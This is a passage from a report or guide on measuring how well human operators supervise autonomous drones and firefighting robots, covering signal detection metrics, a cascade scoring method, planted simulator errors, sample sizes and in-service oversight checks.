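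Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, looked for a way to measure meaningful human control. They considered dynamic task allocation, in which a robot passes morally sensitive decisions to its operator. To score the operator, they borrowed signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from background noise. Each time the robot keeps a decision, the operator's response falls into one of four categories:

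| | Operator takes the decision back | Operator leaves it with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot should have passed it on | Hit | Miss |
| The robot was right to keep it | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A false alarm here means that the operator intervened unnecessarily, while a false alert is a mistake by detection software. The hit rate is hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. The true discovery rate, the share of interventions that were necessary, is hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms.

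Suppose ten drone operators each face five wrong decisions and ten sound ones in the first hour of a shift, and the same numbers in the last hour.

| | First hour | Last hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 50 wrong decisions | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms, out of 100 sound decisions | 20 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| True discovery rate | 67% | 79% |

An agency that tracked only the true discovery rate would think its operators had improved, even though they had let twice as many errors through.

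Another standard measure from the theory, d′ ("d-prime"), helps to explain the change. It estimates how well people can tell wrong decisions from sound ones, regardless of how willing they are to step in:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that the operators overrode, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The result is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 for the first hour and 0.25 − (−1.41) = 1.66 for the last. The operators recognised errors almost as well in the last hour as in the first, but they had become more reluctant to intervene. A shorter shift would probably help more than further training in spotting errors.

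### What five experts thought, and the method that followed

Verhagen and colleagues put six deliberately provocative statements to five researchers from engineering, law, human factors and computer science. Two of them said that the hit rate (the share of necessary interventions the operator makes) matters for meaningful human control, but the true discovery rate (the share of the operator's interventions that were necessary) doesn't, because an operator who steps in needlessly is at least staying aware and keeping responsibility. That makes sense for moral control, but a drone crew should record both rates, because an operator who overrides everything has a perfect hit rate but wastes a lot of battery.

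The group saw control as a matter of degree. Some members warned that a single good or bad result proves little, since an operator in full control can still make a mistake. All five thought that misses caused by overload indicate a lack of control. If the operator was unaware of the problem, the group wanted to know why, because someone who had no way to notice it shouldn't take the blame.

The researchers therefore proposed a method that combines simulated tasks with interviews. It adapts an existing "cascade", in which an evaluator scores several aspects of control in order and a low score limits every score after it. The table shows their example of two operators, scored on a six-point scale that starts at 0.

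| Aspect | Main evidence | Overloaded operator | Inexperienced operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control exercised by the operator | Design of the task and the operator's own rating | 3 | 3 |
| Control exercised by the robot | Design of the task | 2 | 2 |
| Operator's involvement | Questions about the situation during pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding of the robot | Questions about the robot during pauses | 4 | 2 |
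| Ability to interact with it | Hit rate and true discovery rate | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | Interview, and whether outcomes follow fire-service guidelines | 4 | 2 |
| Final score | | 0 | 2 |

The cascade starts with the higher of the two control scores, then at each step takes the lowest score so far. The overloaded operator gets the lower final score but may be easier to help, because only one score is low and fewer messages from the robot might raise it. The inexperienced operator has three weak scores and needs training. Verhagen and colleagues therefore recommend reading every score as well as the final one.

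The experts opposed a pass mark for the final score. An agency still has to decide who may fly, but it can set pass marks for particular errors, such as failing to notice a skipped area. These are easier to justify than a cut-off on a combined scale.

The study is a source of ideas and doesn't show that the method works. It was one online discussion of about 90 minutes among people who had all published on the subject, and one researcher coded the transcript. Verhagen and colleagues also question how well the method would transfer beyond firefighting robots.

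They later used a version of it to score control in their experiment with two simulated firefighting robots. Verhagen reports that understanding of the robot held down the final score in 39% of cases, and ability to interact with it in only 10%. The 10% is surprisingly low, given how rarely participants took back decisions that the more autonomous robot should have passed to them.

This is probably because participants also earned credit for correctly leaving decisions alone. If 5 of a robot's 100 decisions are wrong, an operator who never intervenes behaves correctly 95% of the time but has a hit rate of zero. An agency should therefore report the hit rate separately. The experiment didn't test whether people with higher scores supervise real robots better.

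Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) propose three other measures: whether people feel in control, whether the team's decisions follow official guidelines, and whether those decisions match the person's own moral values. In a simulated pandemic, participants felt more engaged and followed guidelines better when software advised them, or sorted only the patients they assigned to it, than when it sorted every patient alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that felt control can differ from actual control, and that a system can follow guidelines by coincidence. A drone crew could compare how in control each operator feels with the share of errors they catch. An operator who feels fully in control but misses half the errors needs attention first.

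### Planting errors in a simulator

An agency can adapt these ideas by planting errors in simulated missions and setting a deadline for catching each one. The deadline should be the last moment when the operator can still correct the error. For example, the drone needs 8 of its 24 minutes to search the small wood on the moor, so if it skips the wood, the operator has to notice by minute 16.

| Planted error | Search for the missing walker | Patrol of the forest edge |
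|---|---|---|
| Skipped area | The route leaves out the wood; the operator must add it or tell the commander by minute 16 | The drone stops visiting the quiet loop; the operator must notice before the longest allowed gap has passed |
| Wrong map | Somebody has swapped the chances for the wood and a slope; the crew must catch this before take-off | The map lacks a new mast beside the route; the crew must catch this before take-off |
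| False person alert | The software marks a warm rock as the walker; the operator must reject it within 30 seconds | The software marks a sunbather as a collapsed runner; the operator must reject it before anyone sends help |
| Missing alert | The walker crosses the picture without an alert; the operator must mark the spot within 20 seconds | Thin smoke appears without an alert; the operator must report it before the drone flies on |
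| Lost link | The link fails and the drone has no stored home position; the operator must say what it will do and warn the commander within 30 seconds | The link to one of three drones fails; the operator must also keep the other two safe |

Real accidents are a good source of such errors. AAIB (2018) describes a drone that hit a crane on a pre-programmed survey flight. The pilot had flown the same mission before and hadn't allowed for the new crane. In sUAS News' *Parrot Anafi USA UK flyaway* (2021), a police pilot tried the return function during a search, but the drone had no satellite signal before take-off, so it had never recorded its home position. The frozen battery reading from Poole would make another good test.

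The simulator should also include harmless surprises, such as a sensible change of route, to measure false alarms. Some sessions should contain no errors, or operators will learn to expect one. Even then, people who know they are taking a test will probably watch more closely than usual, so the agency should treat the hit rate as a best case.

Timing should start when the first sign of the error appears on the screen. The share of errors caught before the deadline is a better headline figure than the average detection time, which leaves out missed errors. For example, an operator who averages 8 seconds may have caught only six of ten errors. After each deadline, the instructor can pause the simulation to ask questions about situation awareness. At the end of the session, the operator fills in the NASA-TLX and writes a short account of each problem, including when it began and what the drone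 did. The instructor then compares this account with the simulator's log.

The agency should repeat the test in the first and last hours of a normal shift, both with one drone and with the largest number it plans to allow, which is two in the search example and three in the patrol example. The usual observer and commander should take part without extra coaching, because the accident near Toronto depended on what an ordinary officer thought the job involved.

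Agencies may have to adapt their own training simulators for this. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues note in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that most of the test environments covered by one review have been used only once or twice. An agency can compare results from year to year if it keeps the types of error the same and changes where they occur.

### How many errors to plant

Operators can get a perfect score on a short test and still miss errors fairly often. If they miss a fraction p of errors in the long run, the chance that they catch all n planted errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 10%, they would still catch 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence after a perfect score, which is roughly 3/n.

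| Planted errors | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | up to 10% | up to 15% | up to 20% |
| 60 | up to 5% | up to 8% | up to 10% |
| 300 | up to 1% | up to 1.6% | up to 2.1% |

These limits apply only to what the agency has tested. If the 60 errors consist of 15 each of four types, catching all 15 lost links is still consistent with missing up to 18% of them in the long run. If ten operators each face six errors, the 60 results describe the group, and one operator who catches all six could still miss as many as 39% in the long run.

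Comparisons need more data. An agency needs about 75 planted errors in the first hour and another 75 in the last to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 95% to 80%. A small rescue team could pool its results with neighbouring teams that use the same software and procedures.

### Checks once the drone is in service

An agency has no complete list of the errors made on real flights, so it has to look for signs that supervision is weakening. Overrides are the easiest sign to count. Suppose software proposes 200 detours a month and reviews show that 8% of them are poor. Operators who catch 80% of the poor ones should reject about 13 a month. If the log shows only two rejections, this is very unlikely to be chance. Either the software has improved or operators have started approving detours without checking them.

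Approval times can help show whether operators are judging the pictures or just approving them. If a picture takes 20 seconds to judge and most approvals arrive within 3, operators are not judging most of the pictures. Approvals given without opening the picture are an even clearer sign. A second operator can also re-examine 60 past approvals a month without seeing the original decisions. Before blaming anyone, the agency should check how much time the operators had.

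Unanswered alerts should be counted separately, by hour of the shift and number of drones. Where the drone acts unless somebody vetoes it, the log should distinguish alerts the operator opened and let through from alerts nobody opened, because the drone takes the same action in both cases but is supervised only in the first.

On quiet patrols, an agency can occasionally insert a recorded alert, as long as operators know it does this and the software labels the alert as a test once they respond. The agency shouldn't do this in a live search, where a false sighting could draw attention away from the real person.

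Near-miss reports cover what the log can't, such as an operator who took over with seconds to spare or misread a warning. CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme, publishes incident reports with comments from a board. It published one about a drone that injured a child because the case showed the dangers of distraction, even though the account left many questions open. Agencies could likewise circulate their own incomplete reports when they offer a useful lesson.

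They also need to keep the reports in one place. Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council admitted that safety records for police drones were scattered across "personal drives", according to DroneXL (2026). The Air Accidents Investigation Branch had received ten notifications involving police drones since January 2023. Accidents may be rare, or forces may report few of them, and scattered records make it hard to tell which.

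If the software's alerts or route planning change, the planted-error test is worth repeating before the next mission, because operators' habits may no longer fit. Otherwise, the test can be part of regular assessments. sUAS News' *UK Police* (2021) reports that, after one police drone accident, the forces involved were introducing an assessment every six months. If ten operators each face three planted errors at every assessment, the agency collects 60 results a year, enough to reveal a serious decline but not a small one.
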